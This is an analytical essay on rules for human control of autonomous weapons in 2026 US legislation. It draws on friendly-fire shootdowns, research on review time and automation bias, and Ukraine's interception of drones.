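Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, put fewer restrictions on defence in the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Under the act, "ultimate human responsibility" means that a commander or operator can understand the setting in which a weapon operates, supervise its use of force and intervene. Designers would have to make supervision and intervention possible "when appropriate given system design". This qualification matters for protecting vehicles because nobody could take manual control of a grenade interceptor in time to use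 it.

The Pentagon's operational test office would have to certify any weapon that works without supervision before the military fielded it. The office would test whether an enemy could jam or deceive the weapon, and test it again after any significant software update. Kelly's last section protects autonomous weapons that intercept incoming threats, as long as "human supervision remains part of the operational design". This protection is wider than Gillibrand's exception because Kelly does not limit it to local defence, crewed platforms or time-critical attacks.

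Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat from Michigan, introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, it would forbid the Pentagon to kill with autonomous weapons unless people exercised "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The defense secretary could waive the restriction by showing that extraordinary circumstances affected national security.

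Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told Responsible Statecraft that the undefined word "appropriate" could make the bill meaningless. That vagueness also makes the bill unlikely to stop a ship from using a supervised gun. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association considers the exceptions in Slotkin's and Gillibrand's bills strict, but expects a determined Pentagon to find a way around Congress. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict would rather have Congress vote on such weapons than let the executive branch waive the rules. A vote is a stronger check than a waiver, but it is poorly suited to an emergency that gives the military only days to act.

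The proposal that advanced furthest came from Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the senior Democrats on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee and Armed Services Committee. In June, the Armed Services Committee added text based largely on their bill to its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act. The committee also used substantial parts of Kelly's bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Republican majority accepted the provisions.

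The committee's text combines the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" with Kelly's "ultimate human responsibility". It is more specific than the directive about what these involve, and would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon give them enough data to monitor it. The department would also have to keep records of how its weapons select targets. The text would turn the directive's review process into law. But the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the new technology.

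The test office would have to check that the weapons work against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. With too few staff, the office might take months to start reviewing a new interceptor, or might approve it after a superficial check.

In a letter to the armed services committees, ARI (2026) had urged Congress to give service members "final decision-making authority" over the use of lethal autonomous weapons. Even this stricter-sounding wording could mean authority over a mission's limits rather than over each shot. None of the Gillibrand, Schiff and Kelly proposals sets a minimum decision time, such as the five seconds that ARI's Jacqueline Viteznik proposes. Schiff's comes closest by allowing testers to examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and reject a recommendation.

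### The 2027 defence authorisation act

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the act by 18 votes to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. It sent the bill, S. 4784, to the full Senate on June 15. The House instead ordered an update of the policy on AI and autonomous weapons. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had passed only in committee.

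The latest version is the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a House draft dated December 8, 2026, that did not yet have a bill number. It refers to a joint explanatory statement, which lawmakers write to accompany a compromise between the two chambers. One section of the draft concerns standards for "networked, autonomous, kinetic capabilities" against small drones, and another concerns autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. These headings suggest that Congress expects more automation, but they don't establish how much of it a person must approve.

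The draft was not law on that date. The Senate committee's provisions on human judgment will bind the Pentagon only if the enacted version contains them.

The table sets out the rules as they stood in the directive and the 2026 proposals.

| Rule | What needs approval | Exception for urgent defence | Waiver or late notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Development and fielding of some autonomous weapons, by senior officials | Supervised local defence skips the senior review | Deputy secretary may waive the review for urgent military need |
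| Gillibrand, S. 4656 | Any autonomous weapon outside the exceptions, by a vote of Congress | Supervised local defence, if the secretary certifies the weapon | No waiver of the ban; one notice may follow deployment by 48 hours |
| Schiff, S. 4697 | Development and fielding, by senior officials | Supervised local defence skips the review, except near dense populations or essential infrastructure; a second exemption covers some defences with no time for individual approval | None |
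| Kelly, S. 4682 | Fielding of unsupervised weapons, by the test office | Interceptors under human supervision | None |
| Slotkin, AI Guardrails Act | Lethal use without "appropriate" judgment and supervision, by the secretary | Depends on the meaning of "appropriate" | Secretary may waive in extraordinary circumstances |
| Senate committee text | Development and fielding, through the directive's review | The directive's, if the law adopts it with the review | The directive's, if the law adopts it with the review |

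### Which rules the objection affects

The Gravely's crew could have left Phalanx on automatic under both the directive and Kelly's bill. Gillibrand's bill would allow it after certification. Schiff's probably would too, although the gun's other uses might keep it out of the second exemption. None of these rules would have required a sailor to approve the shot, so the simplest form of the objection does not apply to them.

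A more careful version of the argument does apply to Gillibrand's bill. The bill starts from a ban, so any useful defence its exceptions don't describe becomes illegal, and those exceptions use language the Pentagon wrote for a much less important purpose. The grenade interceptor is the most serious case, because people's lives depend on it. Gillibrand could fix this and keep the general ban by stating that a crew supervises such a system if the crew can switch it on and off.

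The objection affects Schiff's bill mainly if individual authorisation is the normal rule. Even then, the bill would require it only when there was enough time or when somebody was likely to be hurt. The harder case is a missile falling towards a city, which may leave no time for approval and whose debris may kill people whether or not the defence hits it. The second exemption would not apply, so automatic fire would be legal only if the commander could approve a whole class of engagements beforehand.

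Crews don't necessarily have to review a target even when they have time. The directive exempts a weapon from senior review because of its purpose, and doesn't require the crew to switch back to manual control when a single slow drone approaches. Gillibrand's exception, like the directive's, is limited to time-critical or saturation attacks. Her bill defines neither term, so a commander could call almost any approaching drone time-critical. Under the rules now in force, a crew with three minutes to identify a target can still let the weapon fire without human approval, unless its own commander requires a person to check the target first.

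## What can a human reviewer add in a few seconds?

Making a crew check a drone before they fire is worthwhile only if the check catches mistakes. Evidence on whether it does comes from official inquiries, which have reconstructed several mistaken engagements, some almost second by second, and from psychologists, who have measured how quickly people take in an unfamiliar scene and how readily they accept a machine's answer.

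### Patriot's two shoot-downs in 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004).

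The crew did query the aircraft through IFF (identification friend or foe), a system in which a friendly aircraft automatically answers a coded radio signal. The Tornado didn't answer, most likely because a power supply had failed without setting off a cockpit warning. The battery couldn't query it in the simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and poor information about other aircraft in the area. They fired in self-defence, within their rules of engagement.

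The inquiry concluded that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because its flight path was changing and the computer would have reclassified it. The extra time would have helped even if the crew had done nothing with it. The inquiry also criticised the computer's criteria for covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of just those Iraq was known to have. It criticised the training too, which taught crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system" but gave them little practice in spotting false alarms.

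ARI gives a much shorter time for the same incident, less than ten seconds, and uses it to argue that an operator with so little time merely witnesses the machine's decision. The British figure is more credible, since the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from American witnesses. Its longer time also makes the incident weaker evidence about very short decision windows, because the crew had time to ask a question but lacked the equipment to get a good answer.

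Army commanders responded by demanding a "second look" before any launch. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's study of the two shoot-downs, describes what happened next in *Patriot Wars*. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so they could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only meant to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired, destroying a US Navy F/A-18 and killing its pilot, Nathan White.

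The human step that commanders had added failed because it didn't require anyone to judge the target. The officer only had to change a launcher's status, and either didn't know or had forgotten that this would release a missile. A separate command to engage a particular track would have been safer and could have been just as quick.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he hadn't cancelled the engagement after launch, which Patriot lets operators do. Hawley thinks the board judged with hindsight, and that the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do. Still, if a person can call off an interceptor in flight, some of the flight time that the earlier formula subtracts from the decision window becomes available for review.

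### Iran Air flight 655

The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US investigation, found that the captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat.

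The ship's Aegis system recorded that the airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Sailors in the control room told the captain that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them. One of them had linked the airliner to a military code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Fogarty's team suggested that the crew, under stress, had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected. The team called this "scenario fulfillment".

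This case is awkward for defenders of human review because the machine's data were right and people misreported them. But the machine displayed the data badly. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, and a sailor had to work out whether the aircraft was climbing or descending from a changing number on a small display. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended better displays when he reviewed the investigation. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, later wrote that he had watched the same aircraft and judged it no threat. An extra minute might have helped the crew of the Vincennes, but an arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing would probably have helped more.

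### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

Iran made a similar mistake on 8 January 2020, when it expected retaliation for missiles it had fired at American forces in Iraq hours earlier. A mobile air-defence unit near Tehran fired two missiles at a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just taken off, killing all 176 people aboard.

Iran's civil aviation investigators reported that the crew had moved the unit and failed to realign it with true north, which left its bearings wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore appeared to be approaching Tehran from the south-west. The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message didn't get through, and he fired without the permission his orders required.

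General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said the operator had ten seconds to decide. The investigators' timeline shows about 45 seconds from detection to the first launch, and another 30 before the second. More time might have let the operator try the radio again. Correct alignment would have shown him an aircraft leaving a civilian airport, and closing the airspace would have kept the airliner on the ground.

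The incident also shows that a strict rule requiring approval can fail if the equipment lets the operator break it. A lock that kept the missiles from launching without a signal from headquarters would have enforced the rule, but it would also have disarmed the unit whenever its radio failed, including during a real attack.

### The Gettysburg

The US Navy has since published a much fuller account of an error with newer equipment. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One hit a jet just after its two crew members had ejected. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths from a second jet. The ship had identified both jets as Houthi cruise missiles, which the carrier's strike group had faced earlier that night.

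The Gettysburg had a recently modernised Aegis system and far better sensors than the Vincennes, as The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* points out. But its link for sharing tracks with other ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening, and its IFF equipment had been faulty for weeks, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). A new shift had come on duty without being told of the IFF fault, The Washington Times (2025) reports. The jets appeared as unknown on the crew's screens, and some of the crew believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

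Other sensors were little help. The ship had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before it fired so that its helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the cruiser had spent seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose air defence it was supposed to direct.

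A person approved these shots. The investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and faulted others for failing to correct him. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their finding that sailors across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists among the causes too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for a subordinate or colleague speaking up firmly when something looks wrong. Investigators also found that the crew relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025).

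More seconds would have done little to help a captain who didn't know his IFF was broken. A warning on the screen or a handover checklist might have prompted him to ask where the returning jets were.

Afterward, somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but for almost five minutes the officer on watch for the strike group gave no order to hold fire. Plans for supervised autonomy rely on a supervisor to stop a mistaken attack much faster than that.

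### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, local time, during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences and promised an investigation.

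According to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, reports after CENTCOM's statement pointed to the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18, who may have launched three missiles while responding to drones. US officials have not confirmed this. If the reports are right, a person looking for drones shot down three large crewed jets, and the case has little to do with automatic fire. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, however, treated the losses as a warning about AI and recalled the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003.

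An American aircraft brought down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, again after a series of drone and missile attacks. Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, report that the military's preliminary explanation was "incorrect targeting". Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that the pilot ejected and was in good condition. The investigation was still open two days later, and nobody outside it could say how long the attacker had, what the sensors showed, or whether a machine recommended the shot.

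### Why the incidents can mislead

In the shoot-downs with published inquiries, the shortest reliable figure for the time a human had is about 45 seconds, for flight 752, and the longest is well over three minutes, for Iran Air 655. A three- or four-second limit therefore did not cause these shoot-downs. Someone chose to fire in every case except the Navy F/A-18 in 2003, so the record gives little support to the claim that a person with more time will catch the error.

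Investigations of shootdowns don't show that reviewers are useless, because investigators seldom look into decisions not to fire. If an operator decides that a supposed missile is an airliner and holds fire, there is no wreckage and usually no public inquiry. In one anecdote from the 2003 Iraq war, a witness quoted by The Register (2004) saw a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst through a door shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" It isn't clear what would have happened without him, but such cases could be common and still go almost entirely unrecorded.

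In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger officer, describes another way a human check can fail. During a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, intercepted radio messages, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. He asked for confirmation and received it, but the people confirming shared the same mistaken expectation. He authorised fire at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

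Ramos nonetheless wants people to make lethal decisions in ground combat, where they have to judge intent. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is less to confuse a sensor. The incidents suggest limiting them to a narrower set of conditions. The Tornado was flying a published route, and the jets in the Gettysburg incident were above open sea. Hawley similarly describes the lower airspace that Patriot defends as cluttered and ambiguous, unlike the edge of space, for which engineers originally designed the logic of its automatic mode.

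### How long it takes to understand a scene

The best evidence on what people can do in a few seconds comes from experiments, many of them about driving. When an automated car hands back control, a driver who has stopped paying attention must quickly work out what is happening on the road. ARI's Jacqueline Viteznik draws on this research for her proposed five-second minimum. She reports that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness, and that they keep improving until about seven seconds, with smaller gains after that.

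*How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), by Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter, is one of the studies behind these figures. They showed 34 people animated clips of traffic on a three-lane road, lasting between one and 20 seconds. After each one, participants placed the other cars on a plan of the road and judged how fast those cars were moving relative to their own. They placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, up to somewhere between seven and 12 seconds, but their judgement of speed was still improving at 20 seconds.

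The second result gets too little attention in the debate about weapons. A reviewer needs to know both where an object is and what it is doing, such as whether it is climbing or diving. The Vincennes crew misjudged whether the aircraft was climbing or diving. Seven seconds may be enough to see the layout of a scene but too little to judge how it is changing, unless the display calculates the change for the viewer.

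People also differ widely in how quickly they respond. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about two and 26 seconds, and tended to take longer if they had been busy with something else. Drivers respond faster in an emergency, but the spread is a reason not to design a weapon around the average operator.

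The analogy with driving has several limits. An air-defence operator may have been following the tracks for an hour and may need only a moment to interpret a new one. But hours without an attack also dull attention. An Army general described Patriot duty to Hawley's colleagues as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A driver also looks directly at the road, while an operator sees a symbol that a computer has already labelled. If the computer has wrongly labelled a track as a missile, looking at the symbol for three more seconds won't reveal the error. Deciding whether to kill someone is also harder than reconstructing a scene, which is what Lu and colleagues tested.

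### Telling friend from enemy

Research on combat identification is closer to the military problem. In a study for Canada's defence research agency, David Bryant and David Smith (2011) compared two aids, one that queries a possible target electronically and one that tracks the positions of friendly forces. ARI cites them as finding that identification became significantly worse when the positions were about ten seconds out of date. Viteznik treats ten seconds as roughly the point where waiting begins to have real drawbacks.

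That inference is doubtful, because a reviewer can take time to think without relying on stale data. A reviewer who spends ten seconds watching a display that updates every second still has fresh information at the end. Even an instant decision is based on stale data if the displayed position is ten seconds old, since an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 2.5 km in that time. The finding supports faster updates and a clear indication of how old each position is.

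An IFF system can confirm a friend but not an enemy, because a lack of reply could mean a hostile aircraft, an airliner or a broken transponder. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands gave participants in a simulated shooting task an aid that answered either "friend" or "unknown". Those told the aid's reliability relied on "unknown" more appropriately than those who had to guess it. The Gettysburg's new shift also had to guess how reliable their equipment was, which was harder because its reliability had just changed.

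### Do people accept the machine's answer?

Automation bias would undermine even a reviewer who had enough time and a good display. The largest experiment on it in a security setting is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who defends the directive. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice from a human or an AI.

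People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the machine. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to follow it too readily, and this bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore leave an operator more prone to over-trust the machine than no course would. The difficulty of the task also influenced participants, as did whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent. The sample represented the general public, not crews defending ships. Trained crews could do better, or they could do worse if, like the Patriot crews, they have learned to trust one system.

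Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) found a stronger effect in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures, then had to decide whether one of them had shown enemies or civilians and whether to fire. A robot gave its opinion, which was chosen at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The task was deliberately uncertain, so some deference was reasonable for participants who assumed the robot had seen the pictures better. Real operators are often in the same position, since the machine has usually processed more data than they have.

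Results from medicine look less bleak. Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt (2012) reviewed 74 studies, mostly of computer systems that advise doctors. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. That harm is serious, but much smaller than one would expect if the doctors had simply approved everything. ARI cites this review and work by Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, for the claim that bias grows as deadlines shrink. This is plausible. The most useful evidence on review would be a test with trained air-defence crews and windows of three to 15 seconds, but nobody appears to have published one.

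### Delay without safety

The Cipher Brief essayist argues that these findings create a dilemma. If reviewers redo the machine's work, they lose much of the speed for which the military bought it. If they don't, their purpose is unclear. Under pressure, they drift towards approving everything, which leaves the defence with "the worst of both options" because it is slower but no safer. As an example from outside the military, the essayist cites Microsoft, which used engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems and hired Americans, called digital escorts, to enter the engineers' changes. The escorts often didn't understand those changes.

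In a 2021 study of air defence that ARI cites, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that decades of using such systems have made this diminished role seem normal. They say operators have been reduced to approving the machine's output, and that human control exists more in doctrine than in practice.

Some arithmetic shows when the dilemma holds. Let q be the share of the machine's recommendations that are wrong, and c the share of those errors that a reviewer catches. Let L be the share of real attackers that become leakers because of the review, whether the reviewer was slow or refused a justified shot. H is the harm done by a wrong engagement divided by the harm done by a leaker. Review does more good than harm if

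q × c × H > (1 − q) × L

A reviewer who approves every engagement has a c of zero, so review is harmful if the delay lets any attacker through. For other reviewers, the table gives the largest loss of defence at which review is still justified, assuming that letting an attacker through is as bad as a wrong engagement.

| Wrong recommendations | Reviewer catches half the errors | Reviewer catches a tenth |
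|---|---|---|
| 2 in 11 | 11% | 2.2% |
| 5 in 100 | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The top row uses Hawley's count for Patriot in 2003, when two of what he calls 11 ballistic missile engagements hit friendly aircraft. The sample is tiny and the system had known faults, so this count doesn't establish a typical error rate.

How much a review weakens the defence depends on whether it uses up a shot. If each shot has an 80% chance of success, as assumed earlier, three shots let through 0.8% of attackers and two let through 4%. Losing the third shot therefore lets through a further 3.2% of attackers, and a reviewer who catches half the errors is worth having only if at least 6% of recommendations are wrong. If the review takes away the second of two shots, that threshold rises to 24%. If it takes away none, as with a slow drone detected far away, even a mediocre reviewer does more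 good than harm.

These thresholds depend heavily on H. Shooting down an airliner with 290 people aboard is far worse than letting one drone hit an empty warehouse, but it may be less bad than letting a missile hit a crowded ship.

c and q are also linked. The Cipher Brief essayist says that AI errors which a human would catch are becoming rarer. That directly reduces the benefit of review, and it probably also makes the reviewer worse at catching the errors that remain. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff inspect luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Similarly, an operator who has seen a thousand correct alerts is more likely to miss a wrong one.

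### What a reviewer can still catch

The best reply to the dilemma is that a reviewer can be useful without redoing the machine's work. The Cipher Brief essayist concedes that people can make a quick sanity check and catch obvious errors that a human would not make, and calls this "genuinely valuable". In one of ARI's examples, a few strips of tape can make an image-recognition system classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, but a person still recognizes it. ARI also warns that modern AI learns its rules from data, so it can be wrong with high confidence in conditions unlike its training. Older systems such as Patriot follow rules that engineers can at least trace afterwards.

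A reviewer can catch a machine's mistake only if they have evidence that the mistake hasn't affected. If tape on a road sign makes software misread it as "speed limit", a reviewer can spot the tape in the camera picture but not from those words alone. The Patriot crew saw a missile symbol, and nothing on the screen showed that the target was a Tornado aircraft.

In several of the shoot-downs, the missing evidence was routine flight information. An airliner was due to leave Bandar Abbas, another had just taken off from Tehran, and the Truman's jets were returning to the carrier. Someone could have put these facts on the display before the alarm, and a reviewer could then have noticed within seconds that the supposed attacker was where a known aircraft was expected.

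The way a machine presents its advice also matters. Goddard and colleagues found some evidence that people follow wrong advice less when the system gives them information instead of a recommendation, shows an up-to-date confidence level, or places its advice less prominently on the screen. Emphasising that the user is accountable may also help. Ramos thinks that AI might have prevented his own error by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. This would give the reviewer a reason to hesitate instead of a recommendation to agree with.

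Hawley doubts that better technology is enough. In his experience, equipment may be the easiest part to fix, and the Army failed mainly because it treated supervising an automatic system as a less demanding version of operating one by hand. Crews need practice with false alarms, which the Tornado inquiry found they lacked. After the Gettysburg incident, the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives, according to The War Zone. The IFF problem also affected other types of ship, so even an excellent crew on another vessel could have faced the same misleading screen.

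Workload is harder to fix in a war. The Gettysburg investigation found that physiological and psychological factors may have impaired the sailors' understanding of what was happening, and a senior Navy official told reporters that 18,000 positions at sea were unfilled. Requiring another approval from a tired operator adds work. Assigning a second person to look only for reasons not to fire may help more, if that person has the authority to interrupt a captain.

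The earlier calculations used a review time of eight seconds. On this evidence, that is about enough for an alert person to take in the layout of a scene and notice an obvious conflict, such as a supposed missile that is climbing along an airliner's route. It isn't enough to work out a trend from raw numbers, discover that the IFF is broken, or reach headquarters by radio. Those jobs have to be finished before the attack, or the display has to do them.

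## Is human approval what slows defence against drones?

Ukraine has to stop large drone raids almost every day, so its experience is the best available test of whether human approval leads to more deaths. In the week of 22–28 November 2026, Russia launched just over 1,900 attack drones and decoys, and Ukraine stopped about 83% of them, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). That is nearly 230 stopped a day. In September and October 2022 combined, Ukraine shot down only about 220 Shaheds, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day*.

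Nearly 60% of the November drones were jet-powered Shaheds, which fly much faster than the propeller-driven model. Ukraine shot down 77% of the jets and stopped 91% of the rest. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, counts 255 jets that Ukraine failed to shoot down and roughly 70 other drones that it failed to stop.

Ukraine's defence against jet-powered drones has improved quickly. Ukraine intercepted about 55% of the 2,730 jets launched in September and was intercepting at least 80% by early December (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). About a third evaded interception in October (Katola, 2026, *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds*). *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) lists 2,688 jets intercepted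 that month, so Russia must have launched around 4,000.

The share of drones intercepted rose as the number of drones increased. It should have fallen if the main constraint had been a fixed number of people approving shots. The figures give little sign that approval limited how many drones were intercepted, although they all come from Ukraine's own officials, and Ukraine may have added staff or loosened its rules.

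Thousands of cheap drones have also appeared in the US and Israeli war with Iran, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, a different essay from the one discussed earlier. American forces there have shot down an Iranian Shahed with Merops, an interceptor-drone system already proven in Ukraine. 24 Канал's *США вперше збили "Шахед" дроном-перехоплювачем, випробуваним в Україні* (2026) reported in July that this was their first combat success with the system.

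### From detection to hit

An interception can begin hundreds of kilometres from the target. A Swedish-supplied radar aircraft flying at 6,000 metres can track aircraft and missiles 300 to 400 km away, while Ukraine's ground radars have a range of about 10 to 100 km. Cheap acoustic sensors and mobile spotting teams help find drones flying below the radar. A digital map then gives all air-defence units the same picture, as the British think tank RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine’s Air Defences* explains.

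Bower and Martire (2026), two American soldiers who took a course in Ukraine on the P1-SUN, describe the next steps in *Interceptor Training and Employment*. The P1-SUN is an interceptor drone that a pilot steers by video. The crew sets up a ground station and a directional antenna, then arms and launches the drone. A navigator, ideally the more experienced of the two, gives the pilot directions to the target and keeps the antenna pointed at the interceptor. The pilot has to catch and destroy the target.

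Training flights lasted roughly 10 to 15 minutes. Combat flights may be shorter, but they still last much longer than the eight seconds assumed earlier for a review. Another interceptor, Blaze, can take up to 10 minutes just to assemble and deploy, its maker told the defence publication Janes.

People can use much of a drone's flight time to identify it. A propeller-driven Shahed takes more than an hour and a half to fly 300 km, and a jet flying at 500 km/h takes 36 minutes. If officers identify a drone early and pass the result on through the shared map, the crew near the target doesn't have to repeat the work. The crew must identify the drone again if it drops out of sight and the sensor data don't show whether the next contact is the same one.

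### What the machine does and what the operator does

A person flies the P1-SUN interceptor throughout, so there is no separate approval step to remove. Newer systems automate more of the work, but "autonomous" can refer to quite different parts of it.

The Cipher Brief essay describes Octopus, a British-Ukrainian interceptor, as a drone that can detect and destroy an attacker without a person approving each intercept. RUSI describes a narrower kind of autonomy, with image recognition guiding Octopus during the last phase of flight. A drone that homes in on its target by itself may still need a person to choose the target and launch it. Official descriptions don't settle whether a person must approve each intercept. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine mentions an "AI-based control system", and a UNITED24 Media report that Ukrainian forces will receive 8,000 of the drones mentions automatic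 guidance.

The Merops counter-drone system detects and classifies drones with radars, cameras and AI, then sends the targets to a control post for "manual or automated decisions", according to UNITED24 Media. Militarnyi's *Merops Counter-Drone System Gains Integration With Various Radars* reports that its interceptors can fly autonomously or under remote control. Outsiders can't easily learn which mode crews use, because the manufacturer strictly limits what journalists may publish. When reporters for LB.ua's *Сам дрон це лише патрон* (2026) visited crews in training, they weren't allowed to photograph even the launch method.

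The US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, an automatic gun system, in July 2026. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* presents it as an example of weapons that attack without a person pulling the trigger. But the essay describes only a system that detects drones, tracks them and aims the gun, and such a system could still require a person to fire.

Blaze has the clearest human approval step. It takes off and approaches the target autonomously, and the operator has to confirm the target visually only when Blaze is within striking range. The operator can then order it to attack, return or self-destruct. Because the interceptor is already on its way while the operator considers the target, approval adds little or no delay. Launching Merops before the final decision is fairly cheap because, according to Forces News, its interceptor can parachute down after a cancelled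 attack and fly again.

| System | What the machine does | What people do | Approval of each target |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1-SUN | Carries the camera and explosive | Fly it to the target and detonate it | Yes, by flying it there |
| Octopus | Guides itself in the last phase | Disputed | Disputed |
| Merops | Detects and classifies targets; can fly itself | Can decide on targets and steer | Depends on the mode |
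| Bullfrog | Detects, tracks and aims | Unclear who fires | Unclear |
| Blaze | Detects, launches and approaches | Confirm the attack near the target | Yes |

### What runs out first

When people fly interceptors by video, radio congestion limits the number of attempts well before human review does. Bower and Martire report that only about six to eight of these interceptors can operate in one area before congestion becomes a serious problem. If each flight takes ten minutes, eight interceptors can make at most 48 attempts an hour. Two reviewers could check 900 targets an hour at eight seconds each, or 120 at a minute each.

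Skilled pilots are scarce too. Nearly half of Bower and Martire's class failed the course's entry flying test, although most had just finished three weeks of preparatory training. Ukraine earlier relied on mobile teams that shot at drones with machine guns, which took about 50,000 people, according to RUSI. Interceptors that are more automated may ease this shortage. Army Recognition's *U.S. Army tests shared counter-drone system with Polish and Romanian forces* reports that American, Polish and Romanian units completed a Merops course in two weeks.

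Detection is another limit, because Ukraine's radar coverage is far from complete. Low-flying drones once reached their targets in larger groups than the local defences could handle. RUSI cites a Patriot battery that faced 75 drones in succession and shot down 73, but still suffered damage. RUSI attributes the problem to tracking and the number of drones, not to human approval.

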